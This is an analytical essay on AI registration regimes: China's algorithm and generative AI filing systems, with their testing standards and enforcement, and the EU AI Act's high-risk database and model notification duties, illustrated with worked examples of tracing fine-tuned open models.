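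On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced its older algorithm-filing site with a single site for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Anyone can search the new site by company, filing name or filing number, according to the technology news site IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026).

The announcement gives no total. Trivium China's and Qian's counts imply growth of about 320 records a month, and at that rate the two lists would now hold nearly 10,000. About 2,200 of those are generative services and apps, which leaves roughly 7,500 deep-synthesis algorithms. Neither count includes recommendation algorithms, so the full total would be higher.

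### One entry per service, whatever the model

A company files an algorithm as it works in that company's service, and the underlying model file has no separate entry. Suppose a tutoring company in Chengdu and a travel agency in Xiamen both download the same version of Qwen and put chatbots on their websites. Each must file, and the register will list them separately. An official with a complaint about the travel chatbot can go directly to the agency, even if its staff fine-tuned the model and never uploaded the result.

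If somebody found a dangerous flaw in that version of Qwen, the same official would struggle to find every service that needs a warning, because none of the public fields that Trivium China lists is for the base model. For the same reason, Trivium China can only guess that most of the 971 records it found with "large model" in their names are lightly fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. The unpublished papers may identify the parent model, although a list of training data sets would not necessarily do so.

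Entries also lag behind the models. Qian reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry, though they are quite different models, and that only a few developers filed again when they updated a model. If the travel agency replaced Qwen with DeepSeek, a public description such as "answers questions about travel" would still be accurate.

In other cases one model has several entries. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a Bit Wise piece by a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, reports that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its own app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses. The second filing helps with tracing because it identifies a company whose technology runs inside other people's products. This works for a supplier like Baidu that sells access, but a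 person who uploads a fine-tune and offers no service would seem not to have to file, unless the authorities chose to treat them as a technical supporter. The register also leaves out tools that companies use only internally.

### Dual filing for generative products

Since 2023 a generative AI service open to the public has also needed a filing under separate rules, a combination Chinese lawyers call "dual filing". By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI filings, and local offices had registered 955 apps that call an already filed model, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

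The 2023 rules refer companies back to the 2022 filing procedure, so their text does not show how the two filings differ. Lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise described the algorithm filing as largely a formality, while the generative filing involved officials testing the model, sometimes over several rounds. Companies usually did the algorithm filing first. Some products needed only that filing, and for others the authorities then asked for the second. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company or the CAC starts the second stage.

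*China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The search and ranking algorithms need algorithm filings, and the generative part needs a generative filing. The lawyers also say that generative algorithms fall under the algorithm filing, which agrees with Bit Wise's account but does not clearly fit their own example. A company would do well to ask its local office which filings it needs.

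Dual filing spreads one product across several entries, which until November 2026 were also split between different websites. The new site should make it easier for the regulator to collect a company's entries, but unless the entries refer to each other, an official still has to work out which of the company's algorithms belong to which product.

### What the regulator has done with the information

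The clearest use of the register is to identify who has not filed. Yin and colleagues write that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. App stores now check compliance before they list a service. An early sign of this came in July 2023, when the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023) quote the operator as telling developers that their apps lacked the permits needed in China and that they should ask professionals how to comply with the deep-synthesis rules. App stores can apply such checks to thousands of small developers whom the CAC would never visit, but the checks don't cover software that people download from elsewhere.

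Cases in which officials learned something from a filing and acted on it are much harder to find. None of the following accounts of enforcement attributes any of the action to the register. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (September 2025) describes ten enforcement cases, one of which concerned a safety assessment for deep synthesis. In May 2026 the CAC reported the first results of a "negative list" of algorithmic practices on food-delivery and similar platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms*. A law firm's monthly digest, 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July. That is more than the estimated number of deep-synthesis entries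 in the register, so many of these products had probably never been filed.

### Criticisms, and the case for the system

The most common complaint is that the public entries contain too little information, which is a fair criticism if the register exists to inform the public. Users can find out who is responsible for an algorithm but learn almost nothing about how it treats them. Sheehan and Du contrast this with model cards, which often report how well a model performs for different groups of people. They write that Chinese citizens are not invited to judge an algorithm's bias, and that the government decides what counts as a risk.

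The fuller filings have a different weakness because companies write them about themselves, and it is uncertain whether anyone at the CAC can check them. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simple wording to explain themselves to CAC officials. Officials who cannot follow a self-assessment still have someone to punish if it turns out to be false, but they get little advance warning.

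The objection about content control concerns the system's purpose. The duty to file depends on a service's power over public opinion, and the same rules require platforms to spread "positive energy". A register for product safety would use a different test, perhaps the number of users or the kind of decision the algorithm makes. The CAC's test covers IKEA's shopping assistant but, as Qian notes, excludes internal corporate systems, however much harm they might do. However, a government could assign a number to a service and a company without censoring content.

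Sheehan and Du make the best case for the system. They argue that before 2022, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even from a skeletal list, officials can learn which algorithms matter and whom to ask for more information, and they can use the list as "scaffolding" for later demands. Sheehan and Du compare the system to China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders called futile but which the government gradually tightened until they worked.

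Later events partly support this. Sheehan notes that the rules on recommendation and deep synthesis "created and amended" the register between them, and the generative AI rules of 2023 then reused its procedure. Officials added testing to a filing duty companies already knew, so they didn't have to build a new system.

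## China's filing of generative AI services

The second filing, for chatbots, image generators and similar products, adds tests of the model's responses to questions. Its legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August.

The Measures cover any organisation or individual who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If the service meets the public-opinion test in the algorithm rules, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file. After launch, the provider is responsible for the output as a publisher would be. When illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and report the matter to the authorities.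 Inspectors can require the provider to explain the training data and how the algorithm works.

### Two tracks

The Measures mention only one kind of filing, but the regulator runs two procedures. A company that offers a service with its own model makes a filing. According to Guangzhou's industry bureau, the application goes to the provincial internet office, which passes it up to the CAC, and the CAC publishes a number once the filing succeeds. A company whose app directly calls an already filed model needs only an app registration, which the local office handles itself.

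A recipe app in Hangzhou might send its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers and display the answers. DeepSeek's model is already filed, so the app's owner registers with the office in Zhejiang province and does not have to test the model again. Foreign companies can use the same route. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), from a firm that sells services to such companies, advises that a product built directly on a filed model will probably need only the lighter procedure. This resembles the model families that McKernon and colleagues proposed, in that one demanding check on a model covers many products that depend on it.

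Operators on both tracks must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This partly fills a gap in the algorithm register, whose public entries have no field for the base model. Anyone who opens the recipe app can find out that it uses DeepSeek's model. Local offices could presumably also list every app that uses a given filed model, because they have to check which model an app calls to register it properly.

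### What a filing involves

Since 1 November 2025, the technical requirements for filings have come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Universities and state institutes helped draft it, as did Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, whose models have to meet it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the state to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of others' rights, such as using someone's likeness without permission. The last two, inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. No category specifically covers help with making biological weapons, the danger for which McKernon and colleagues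 wanted a much lower registration threshold.

A company preparing to file would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a further check by hand of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, at least 96% must be clean.
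2. **Write the test questions.** The bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. The company updates it every month.
3. **Write the refusal tests.** The model should refuse one set of at least 500 questions and answer another set of at least 500. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.
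4. **Test and correct the model.** At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000 answers, up to 100 could therefore fail.
5. **Prepare to run the service.** The company builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, sets up a channel for complaints and appoints staff to monitor the service. It also announces when it will suspend users who keep entering illegal requests.
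6. **Apply.** The company submits its papers to the provincial office. Officials then run their own tests, as Bit Wise's lawyers described.

The 5% and 90% limits are requirements, while the sizes of the question banks and the spot checks come from an appendix of reference methods. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete hard and replace their models quickly. Under the standard's model and safety requirements, a company must repeat its own assessment after an important update but doesn't need a new official test.

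### One open model, four uses

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so other people can use them without its help. Their obligations to the authorities depend on how they use the weights.

Posting the weights does not appear to create any duty under the Measures. They regulate services that generate content for the public, and weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. DeepSeek needs a filing because it runs a public chatbot. Someone who only uploads a fine-tune would seem to need no filing, as under the algorithm rules. Officials might take a broader view of open-source material, since they removed nine open datasets in a 2026 campaign, but the campaign's published results do not mention model weights.

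**Internal use is exempt.** The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In *平衡与发展* (2023), 段, 蔡 and 金, lawyers at Han Kun, write that officials added this exemption after the public commented on an earlier draft. It relieved many companies that wanted to use generative AI internally but were worried about the rules.

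The exemption became more important in early 2025, when Chinese organisations rushed to install DeepSeek's models. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide to the legal risks, 李 and 徐 cite a newspaper report that government service systems in Guangdong and Jiangsu had connected to the models. China's three big telecoms operators had also started working with DeepSeek. Zhejiang University launched an assistant that combined DeepSeek-V3 with several AI agents.

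A hospital that installs the same model on its own server to help doctors summarise patients' notes needs no generative AI filing, even though a wrong dose in a summary could hurt someone. If the hospital put the model on its website to answer patients' questions, the Measures would apply, and the hospital would have to file or register if officials thought the service could influence public opinion.

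The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning agency, advise government offices to use only filed, market-tested models for general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. County governments should in principle share the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Provinces are to keep a "unified ledger" of computing power, models and data sets.

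The state therefore acts as the kind of customer Hadfield and colleagues had in mind, one that refuses to buy from an unregistered developer. However, the guidelines are, by their own description, a basic reference, which is weaker than a ban. They also let departments train specialised models for work such as assisting law enforcement, without repeating the advice to use a filed model. A faulty model would arguably matter most in these uses.

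Some institutions keep their own records of local models. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal registration form, covers projects that only their own researchers use. Anyone who has fine-tuned an existing model must give its name and website, and say whether it is Chinese or foreign and whether they got it free or through a commercial deal. They must also say whether the base model has a filing and, if so, give the number, the date and the organisation that filed it. With these answers, the university could find every declared project derived from a faulty model. The form shows that such a record is easy to design, but it works here because the university knows its staff and students.

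The sellers of ready-made systems are another possible source of information. Instead of installing a model themselves, many organisations can buy an "all-in-one machine", a computer supplied with a large model. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that China's cybersecurity standards committee consulted in November 2025 on draft security requirements for these machines, covering their developers, manufacturers, deployers and users. A seller who kept a customer list could warn buyers about a flaw, but nobody has such a list for downloaded copies of a model.

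**A public app that calls the model** needs an app registration, as the recipe app did. It is less clear whether registration is enough if the app's owner downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them unaltered on a rented server. The CAC's description of the lighter track covers apps that directly call a filed model through an interface "or other means", which could include an unaltered local copy. In that case the displayed name and number would be accurate, but DeepSeek could not see how people used the copy or correct it.

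**A public app built on a fine-tune** probably needs a full filing. The Measures regulate "optimization training" as well as the original training, and the standard counts the data for both as training data. The lighter track is also based on the assumption that the filed model is the one answering. If a tutoring company trains DeepSeek's model further on exam papers, it is offering a model that officials have not tested and whose safeguards the fine-tuning may have weakened.

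The boundary would be hard to enforce. A company could add a small adapter to the filed model and avoid a filing by describing the result as a direct call. A user, or an official who could only use the chat window, would see the same model name and filing number either way.

The standard's requirements for data, models and safety measures do not oblige the tutoring company to build on a filed model. The Measures require a base model from a "lawful source" but do not define the phrase. On the text alone, a company could therefore fine-tune a foreign model that nobody has filed in China and then file the result as its own.

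The standard's rule on disclosing the foundation model is weaker than its other transparency rules. Companies "shall" publish whom the service is suitable for, but "should" publish which foundation model it uses. They must also give users a summary of the models in the service, but a company's own brand name might be enough. If the tutoring company called its fine-tune "Exam Friend", the public might see only that name.

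### How many services have filed

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 filings at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. For 2025, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports 446 new filings and 330 new app registrations. The table's mid-2026 row is the end-of-August totals in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (Yicai, 2026) minus the July and August additions. The latest figures are from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办).

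| Date | Filings | App registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

App registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps and the CAC accepted 133 filings. In January and February, the numbers were 46 and 48, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This would happen if more companies were building on models that others have filed, but stricter checks on existing apps could have the same effect.

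Filing work is spread unevenly across local offices. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

These numbers look small beside the growth of the industry. In the first half of 2026, the CAC and its local offices added 403 entries (240 filings and 163 app registrations). In the same six months, 55,000 generative AI companies were founded, according to the market regulator's figures in MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). That is about one new entry for every 136 new companies.

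Compliance can't be measured from the published figures, because they omit the number of generative services that are open to the public and fall under the opinion test. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that 99% of the companies are breaking the rules. The market regulator counts companies and the CAC counts services, and one company can have several services or none. A new company may still be developing its product, or may sell only to businesses for internal use. Many of the 403 entries must also belong to companies founded earlier, since preparing a filing takes time.

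### Models that run on phones

A model on a phone can answer without contacting a server, so it doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a service run by an operator between the model and the user. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published its first separate list of on-device services, with seven entries from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Three more followed in September, including one called YOYO Claw, according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). All ten count towards the 1,245 filings.

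News outlets used different terms for the step. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) described it as regulatory approval, while MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) used the word "registered" but also called it the removal of a key regulatory hurdle. Calling it a hurdle is more informative than "registered" because the step works like a licence.

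The national standard sets extra rules for these services. Users must activate them through official channels. The phone must check the output against a keyword list and keep safety logs, which it can upload when online or export locally. The provider must send out updated keywords and fixes, and remind users who haven't installed a major update for a long time.

These rules suit phone makers, who can still reach a device after selling it. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them in a hobbyist's app gets no reminders and sends no logs. The filing therefore covers the model as one manufacturer supplies it, not the weights themselves.

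植德律师事务所 reports in its July digest that several flagship Samsung phones will carry MiniCPM, a family of small open models from the Beijing company ModelBest. People had downloaded these models more than 38 million times. Samsung's entry in the CAC's list is just "Samsung Galaxy AI", so a reader could not tell from it whether MiniCPM was involved. Nubia's entry includes the name of ByteDance's model, Doubao, so an official could trace it to ByteDance, but only because Nubia happened to choose that name.

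### Enforcement and the app stores

In April 2025 the CAC started a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* translates the official plan, whose first target was illegal products, including those that had skipped filing or registration. The same item covered apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone voices or faces without consent. The CAC also criticised registered products that lacked proper safeguards in fields such as medicine and finance, which had led to problems such as "AI prescribing". It evidently didn't regard registration as proof of safety.

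Officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by 20 June, including mini-programs (small apps that run inside another app), web applications and agents, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The figure does not separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke other rules.

TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai officials took down about 2,700 AI agents and penalised three services for failing to meet registration requirements. The city then had 82 filed models and 87 registered apps. Agents are especially hard to cover with a register of services because an ordinary user can make one on a platform in minutes. Registering each one separately would overwhelm the local office, so in practice officials rely on the platform to remove the bad ones.

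A second campaign began in April 2026 and was to check large models for registration compliance, among other things, according to the government site gov.cn. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes the products dealt with in the campaign's first stage as websites, apps and agents. Many may have broken rules on content or labels rather than the duty to file. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a later count of 2,400 apps removed or penalised for offences such as impersonation and content harmful to children.

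The initial penalties in the Measures are mild. Where no other law sets a punishment, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For most companies, losing access to customers through app stores is probably a greater threat.

App stores' checks have become more routine since the removals of July 2023. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require platforms that list apps to check whether an app generates content and whether it has the required labels, according to 解, 任 and 周. In the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a dedicated review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, the 植德律师事务所 digest reports. In November 2025 the CAC itself ordered a batch of apps to correct missing labels and took some of them off the stores, according to Bird & Bird.

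A store reviewer can compare the filing number on an app's details page with the official list, which takes minutes and needs no knowledge of AI. This check catches an app that has no number or has copied somebody else's. It can't catch an app that displays a genuine number but uses a different model from the one filed, unless the reviewer also tests the app's answers.

### What stays out of sight

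The lag Qian noticed between entries and models appears to continue. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one generative service's filing, although more than 1,100 services had filed by the end of August. Some updates may be too minor to report, and companies may be reporting others privately.

The largest gap is in the uses the Measures exempt. When a hospital or a factory installs an open model for its staff, nobody has to inform the CAC, and the developer doesn't know about the installation. If researchers found a hidden flaw in a DeepSeek release, officials could write to the companies with filings and ask local offices to contact the registered apps. To reach hospitals, they would have to publish a general warning or ask the health authorities to find out which ones had installed that version.

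## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has no general exemption for internal use, whereas China's rules exempt a hospital that installs an open model for its own doctors. Duties under the Act depend mostly on what a system is for, so a company that builds a tool to sort its own job applicants must register it just as a software seller would. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is to run the database and make most of it public. It hasn't built the database yet, so the legal text is the only basis for assessing it.

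### Which systems need an entry

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections.

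*Article 49* requires registration only for the uses listed in Annex III, so AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical scanner does not have to be registered under it. Providers of critical-infrastructure systems register with national authorities rather than in the EU database, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company.

A provider may conclude that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists four conditions, any one of which can justify this: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles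 people, which roughly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data, can never be exempt.

The EU database registers AI systems by their use, so it does not cover a model without a set use. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general fine-tune on Hugging Face has neither an interface nor a high-risk purpose, so its uploader does not have to register it. Even a fine-tune named "CV-ranker" seems to be only a model until somebody builds a tool around it.

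### What providers and public bodies enter

The provider registers itself and its system before selling the system or putting it into use. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the current fields. The provider enters its contact details, the system's trade name and a reference for tracing the system. It describes the system's intended purpose, the components and functions the system supports, the data the system uses and, briefly, how it works. It also lists the EU countries where the system is available, states whether it is still on the market, and uploads the instructions for use and a signed declaration that the system complies with the law. The provider must keep all of this up to date.

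The EU database is a register, not a licensing scheme. Providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, much more than under China's algorithm rules.

Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems, such as city councils, must also register before using them, entering their own details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to the passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A public authority that finds no entry for a system must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. This rule is a narrow version of the customer check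 that Hadfield and colleagues wanted to impose on everyone.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the database to be searchable, machine-readable and mostly public. The main exception is a closed section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there omit the operating logic and the instructions for use. Police must register a live facial recognition system before using it in public places, although in urgent cases they may start before registering. Entries for real-world trials of high-risk systems are also closed to the public unless the provider agrees to open them.

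It is easier to justify keeping police methods secret than keeping secret which products a police force uses. The closed section does not stop officials from tracing a system, but it disadvantages the people judged with that system, and the journalists and researchers who might have examined it for them.

### A CV-screening tool built on a downloaded fine-tune

Suppose a small software firm in Ghent wants to sell a tool that reads job applications and scores the applicants. It finds a model on Hugging Face that a pseudonymous user made by fine-tuning Unsloth's compressed copy of Qwen on office documents. The firm downloads the model, writes instructions for scoring applicants, adds a page for uploading CVs, and sells the result as "TopFive".

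The firm is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. Annex III lists sorting applications and evaluating candidates, and scoring people from their CVs is profiling, so the firm can't claim the exemption. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter wouldn't help. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The draft was published in May and is not binding.

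| Who | Must register here? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, which made Qwen | No | Nothing |
| Unsloth, which compressed it | No | Nothing |
| The pseudonymous fine-tuner | No | Nothing |
| The Ghent firm | Yes, before the first sale | The firm, the product, its purpose and the countries of sale |
| A private employer that buys TopFive | No, but it may | Nothing, unless it volunteers |
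| A city council that buys TopFive | Yes, before use | The council, a link to the firm's entry and two summaries |

The entry would reveal very little about the model. No field covers the base model, its version or the site it came from. The closest fields are the descriptions of components and operating logic, and the firm could probably satisfy both by writing that a language model compares each application with the job description. The firm might mention Qwen in the instructions for use, but Annex VIII doesn't require it to.

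The firm must also keep technical documentation, available to authorities on request, that covers any pre-trained tools it took from third parties and how it changed them. An official handling a complaint about TopFive could find the firm in the database, ask for this documentation and learn which fine-tune the tool contains. What else she could learn about the fine-tune would depend on the model card, since the firm may know only what its uploader wrote there. The request would normally come from a national authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model mainly when the same corporate group made both.

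Tracing a model to the tools that use it is much harder. If researchers found that the fine-tune marked down applicants with foreign surnames, the official could not search the database for every tool that contains it. She could write to every provider whose entry mentions a language model, because the database would have their addresses, but this would be slow. China's rule that apps must display the name of the filed model they call is more useful here when the name is accurate.

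The database also omits how many employers use TopFive and how many applicants it scores. If the firm replaced the fine-tune with a different model next year, every field could stay the same. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose, but the firm first decides whether its change was substantial.

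### Becoming a provider by changing the use

The Ghent firm is by definition a provider, because it built a system from a model. Article 25 covers people who start from someone else's finished system. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that they take on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or repurpose another system for a high-risk use.

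If an employer sets up a general-purpose office chatbot to score job applicants, a use the chatbot's maker never intended, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to register it. This sensibly puts the duty on the party that chose the risky use, but that party may also be the least likely to know the law, and many personnel departments would not suspect that they had become AI providers.

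It is also unclear how much an employer must do before Article 25 applies. The draft guidelines give great weight to the provider's stated purpose, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that providers of multi-purpose systems must describe the potential uses. If a recruiter pastes a few CVs into a chatbot just once, that may not legally change the system's purpose, and probably nobody outside the company would find out.

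The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it has to help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The amendment also lets authorities fine providers who refuse. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which is easy to do in the terms of use.

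Under a related rule, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the pseudonymous fine-tune counts as a general-purpose model, the Ghent firm would seem to need a written agreement with an uploader known only by a username. Perhaps a licence or model card could serve as the agreement. The article does not cover what should happen if the uploader never replies.

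### Free and open-source systems

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. It still applies to systems marketed or put into service as high-risk, to those with transparency duties, such as chatbots, and to those the Act bans, which since 2 December 2026 include apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The Ghent firm would still have to register if it published TopFive's code and gave the tool away.

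The exemption therefore matters less than it first appears, because a general fine-tune needs no entry, whatever its licence, and a finished CV screener needs one even if it is free. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under a different chapter.

The Act regulates supply in the course of a commercial activity, including supply free of charge, so a student who posts a complete CV screener as a hobby may not have to register it. A public employer could not lawfully use the unregistered screener. A private employer has no equivalent duty to check for an entry, though it might become the provider itself if it adapted the screener or put its own name on it.

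### The dispute over self-exempted systems

The 2024 Act required providers to register even systems they had judged not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus. It said the change would reduce the registration burden for systems that are used in high-risk areas but perform tasks that are not high-risk.

The case for the proposal is reasonable. If their providers are right, these systems are harmless enough to be exempt from every other high-risk requirement. A tool that sorts applications by date is unlikely to harm anyone, and a database full of such tools would be harder to search. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea.

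Civil society groups and some legislators objected that dropping registration for exempt systems could create an enforcement loophole. Providers decide whether their own systems are exempt, and an exemption saves them a lot of money. Authorities could still have requested the written reasoning, but without an entry they often would not have known it existed. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's two data-protection bodies also urged legislators to keep the registration duties, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

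The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the duty in the deal they reached in May 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that the requirement had been restored, and the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* called this a reversal of earlier drafts. The final law describes the entries as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens them.

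The provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions it relies on. It no longer has to summarise why the condition applies or list the countries where the system is available. Without the summary, readers will see a claim such as "narrow procedural task" but not the argument for it. Losing the list of countries is a bigger practical problem, because an Irish official will have no field showing which of these systems are available in Ireland.

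The critics had the better argument. The entry is short, and the provider has to write its assessment anyway, so abolishing registration would have saved little. The database lets officials see and question a provider's claim to the exemption, but it will not reveal providers that ignore the Act or do not realise that their tool falls in a listed area. Authorities can penalise misclassification, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes, but only if they find the system.

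### New dates, and a database still to come

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Only the first date affects this database, which doesn't include the product systems. The legislators attributed the postponement mainly to delays in finishing the technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that Italy and Ireland had set up supervisors but that several other countries had not appointed theirs.

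The database is currently empty. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the Omnibus did not postpone the article that requires registration, so companies may have had to register since 2 August 2026.

That reading is hard to defend. The postponed sections include Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk, and without it the duty has no legal class of systems to cover. Companies also have nowhere to send an entry. Secure Privacy treats December 2027 as the deadline, and most firms will probably do the same. Still, the legislators were careless to leave the question open.

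Even after that date the database will fill slowly. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules until its provider significantly changes its design. Selling one unit is enough to qualify, so if the Ghent firm lawfully sold a single copy of TopFive in November 2027, it could keep selling that version for years without an entry. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Tech Policy Press quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that the timetable rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early.

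The rule could also discourage firms from fixing faulty models. If the Ghent firm learned that its fine-tune was biased and replaced it with a better model, the replacement might count as a significant change in design and make the whole Act apply to TopFive. By keeping the biased model, the firm would avoid registration and the much more expensive duties that come with it.

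## EU notification of general-purpose models and the one-third rule

The EU database of high-risk systems does not cover Alibaba, Unsloth or the pseudonymous fine-tuner behind TopFive, because none of them offers a system for a listed use. A separate chapter of the AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of those models.

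The European Commission explained its reading of this chapter in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a written prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

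### What a provider must notify

The duty to notify applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will.

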